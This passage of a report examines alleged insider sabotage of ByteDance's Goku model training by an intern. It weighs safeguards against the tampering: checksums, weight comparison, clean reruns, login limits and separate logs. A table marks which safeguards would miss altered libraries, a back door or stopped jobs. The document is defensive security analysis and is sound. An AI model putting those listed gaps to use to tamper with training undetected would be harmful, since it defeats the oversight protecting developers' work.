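Shuffling by the clock would have failed this test at once if the test used the same shuffling routine as the real runs. An altered optimizer or clipping routine would have failed if it acted during the 50 steps. The test would usually have missed the rare stalls. At the earlier estimate of 280 exchanges per step, 50 steps contain 14,000 exchanges, so even at the highest reported odds, 1 in 262,144, a stall would have occurred in only about one test in twenty.

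Another way to detect the reversed updates is to have a program calculate a checksum of each process's copy of the weights and raise an alarm if two differ. In the one-weight example, the copies would have held 2.35 and 1.65 after the first step, and the program would have stopped the run.

For a model of Goku's size, this check takes almost no time. If each GPU holds one billion weights at four bytes each, it has to read four gigabytes, which takes a few milliseconds on a modern GPU. At nine seconds a step, checking every 100 steps would mean a check about every 15 minutes, and would limit the damage to those 100 steps plus any work since the last good checkpoint.

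However, matching copies can all be wrong, as when every process doubles its gradients or learns from the same damaged T5 features. Somebody who has altered PyTorch might also alter the comparison, so the check should run from a separate, protected copy of the code. Some training methods divide a single copy of the weights among all the GPUs, which leaves nothing to compare.

A mismatch doesn't prove sabotage, because failing chips and ordinary bugs can cause one too. The check can reveal those problems as well, so engineers have good reason to install it even if they trust all their colleagues.

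### A clean rerun and a small inquiry

When a team runs out of ordinary explanations for failures, it can rerun the job in an environment that shares as little as possible with the old one, using different machines, a new container, freshly downloaded libraries and models, and a new folder that only a few people can open. If the failures stop, the cause was probably something the team replaced. That could still be a bad cable or an old driver rather than tampering, so the next step is to put the old parts back one at a time.

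A clean rerun would have been far more informative in July than in May. Goku could hardly run for two or three hours in July, so a single day without a failure would have been decisive. At one failure every two and a half hours, the chance of a day without one is less than one in ten thousand, while a healthy run at Llama 3's failure rate has such a day about two times in three.

In May, when runs reportedly failed every day or two, even a week of runs might not have been enough to tell the old environment from a healthy one. Suppose the old environment failed every 1.5 days on average and a healthy one would fail every 2.6 days. The old environment would have three failures or fewer in 31 percent of weeks, and the healthy one in 72 percent. A week with so few failures would therefore have been encouraging but not conclusive. Comparing the installed files would have given a clearer answer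 in a few seconds.

The people who test for tampering with a clean rerun should not announce it in the group that discusses every fault. If Tian used the daily meetings to adjust his code, as colleagues allege, he could also have adjusted it for a rerun that everyone knew about. Two or three people, including at least one from outside the team, would be enough to run the test. They should copy the suspect container before anyone restarts it, so that investigators can examine it later.

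A secret inquiry damages trust. It can easily turn into a search for the least popular colleague, and in May there would have been no good reason to suspect anyone. Investigators should therefore begin with machines and files, and look at an individual's records only after finding a change that nobody can explain. By that standard, the altered shuffling routine would have justified an inquiry immediately, rather than after Tian had given his explanation and a night had passed.

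A team also has to decide when to start looking for tampering. One sensible trigger is a failure that returns on several replacement machines after the old ones passed their tests. Another is a fault that disappears whenever engineers rebuild the container. If the team agrees on the triggers beforehand, nobody has to accuse a colleague to start the search.

### What each safeguard would have caught

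In the table, "blocks" means the safeguard would probably have prevented the act, and "exposes" means it would have given the team a clear sign of it. Tian admits only to what is in the last column.

| Safeguard | Noise in T5 | Reversed or enlarged updates | Shuffling by the clock | Missed exchanges | Back door | Stopped or frozen jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only files with checksums or signatures | Blocks, unless he supplied the features | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
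| Fresh containers and library comparison | Misses | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Misses | Misses |
| No logins or administrator rights on others' machines | Misses | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Misses | Blocks |
| Safe checkpoint formats and loading | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Blocks in a checkpoint, misses in a folder | Misses |
| Records on a separate server | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes |
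| Repeatable tests and weight comparison | Misses | Exposes most | Exposes | Mostly misses | Misses | Misses |
| Clean rerun and closed inquiry | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes, but slowly |

These judgements assume that each safeguard works as intended. In the row on logins, for example, that means nobody on the debugging team let Tian in, and in the row on separate records, it means that the records cover shared storage and somebody reads them.

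### If Tian's account is right

On Tian's version there was no altered library and no bad model file, so checksums, fresh containers and matching weights would have found nothing.

If he got into the other intern's jobs by logging in to the machine running them, login limits would have blocked him. If he used a scheduler permission instead, the team would have needed a rule that only a job's owner or a named administrator could stop it. A central record of stop commands would have shown which account sent each one, probably on the first day.

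A clean rerun would have been a slow way to check whether the new environment had solved the problem. Five acts of tampering in ten days is one every two days on average, so the other intern would have needed about six days without an incident to be 95 percent sure.

For frozen jobs, a simpler safeguard would be an alarm that sounds when a job's GPUs have been idle for, say, ten minutes. It wouldn't show who froze the job, but it would greatly reduce the damage.

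The team could also have dealt with the complaint behind Tian's actions. If one intern was holding too many GPUs, a limit on how many each person could use at once, which Slurm can enforce, would have freed the rest. If that intern was also stopping other people's jobs, as Tian says, a public record of every stop, with a required reason, would have given the team leader stronger evidence than complaints. The complaint does not excuse what Tian did, but these measures would have removed his stated reason for doing it.

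### What official guidance recommends

NIST published a guide by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues in February 2024, a month before the earliest tampering the intern's coworkers allege. It covers shared supercomputers, including those that train AI models. The guide divides a cluster into an access zone where users log in, a management zone for administrators, a computing zone and a storage zone. It lists malicious insiders among the threats.

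Guo and colleagues' advice on cleaning machines between jobs comes closest to what Goku needed. They recommend resetting the GPUs, rebooting, and checking that critical files have not changed, but say operators must balance this against keeping the machines busy. The file checks would have caught the altered PyTorch only if they had covered the libraries inside containers.

Besides limiting logins, the more specific 2025 draft calls for extra proof of identity, such as a phone code, when a user switches accounts within the cluster. If ByteDance had applied that rule to administrator rights, unattended scripts would have had trouble replacing system files.

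The draft would have helped less with keeping records. Guo et al. follow advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and give the computing and storage zones the lowest priority for detailed logging. This makes sense against outsiders, who have to get through the access zone, but the tampering the intern's colleagues describe took place in the computing and storage zones. The draft also warns that cutting records of administrator actions may be riskier than cutting other records. An operator who heeded this warning would probably have kept the records that mattered most in this case.

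NIST announced the final version of its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* on 4 May 2026. According to its abstract (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), the overlay adapts 60 security measures to research clusters and is meant for their administrators and security managers. Organisations outside the US government, including companies in Beijing, are not obliged to follow NIST's advice.

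In July 2024 NIST advised developers of generative models to protect training data and weights against tampering and to check data before using it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, concentrates on theft. Some of its advice, such as giving fewer people access to the weights, would also make sabotage harder.

There is little public evidence of how far AI laboratories follow any of these practices. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, is one of the more open. In May 2025 it described more than 100 security measures for a new model, including a second person's approval for any access to the weights. The measures were mainly meant to prevent theft. Laboratories rarely publish who can log in to their research machines or edit the libraries there, which are the details that matter most for the kind of tampering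 the colleagues describe. Google and Nvidia staff helped lead the work on model signing, which shows interest at those companies but not how widely their own researchers use it.

### The cost to research speed

虎嗅网 argues that nobody on the team would have slowed their own experiments to guard against colleagues. That is probably true, and it is the best argument against strict separation. If each of the 28 starts in ten days had waited 15 minutes for a second person's approval, the job would have lost seven hours, or 3 percent of its time. The interruptions would also have broken researchers' concentration, and people would have looked for ways around the rule.

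Guo and colleagues accept in the 2024 guide that researchers may value security only if it doesn't slow them down much. They advise operators to measure how much each tool reduces performance before deciding whether the loss is acceptable.

The checks that restrict nobody do well by that test. Comparing libraries, verifying T5 and comparing copies of the weights would add perhaps a minute to each start and almost nothing afterwards. On 800 GPUs, with 28 starts every ten days, that minute would use about 3,400 GPU-hours over the 91 days from the beginning of May to 30 July. The earlier estimate for stalls alone was 250,000 GPU-hours. The checks would therefore save at least as much computing time as they use if they prevented a loss of that size in about one project in 70.

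Sabotage on that scale may occur in fewer than one project in 70, though too few cases are known to estimate the rate. But the same checks also find common problems such as corrupted downloads, failing chips and machines with the wrong version of a library. A team could justify most of the checks on those grounds alone, without telling its members that it suspects them.

These checks mostly expose tampering after it has begun, so they cannot replace every limit on access. This is clearest when someone stops a job, because the damage is immediate and there may be no altered file to find. Removing researchers' permanent administrator rights on other people's machines would be somewhat inconvenient, but most researchers seldom need them. Requiring approval for every experiment would be much more inconvenient and add little protection, since a busy reviewer would be unlikely to notice a well-hidden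 change.

凤凰网科技 similarly argues that trust can't replace access limits, records of who did what, and ways to trace faults. Trust also suffers without them, and good records would have spared Goku's engineers much of their self-doubt.

### Has ByteDance changed anything?

ByteDance is not known to have described any change to its access rules, in its 2024 statements or since. The colleagues published their statement in October 2026, and the company had not responded to the new allegations by the next day, according to 凤凰网科技.

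ByteDance may have tightened its rules without announcing it, since few companies publish details of their internal security. The 2025 Goku paper comes closest to a public sign of this because it mentions malicious attacks, but the checkpoints it describes would not stop an intern from accessing a colleague's machine.
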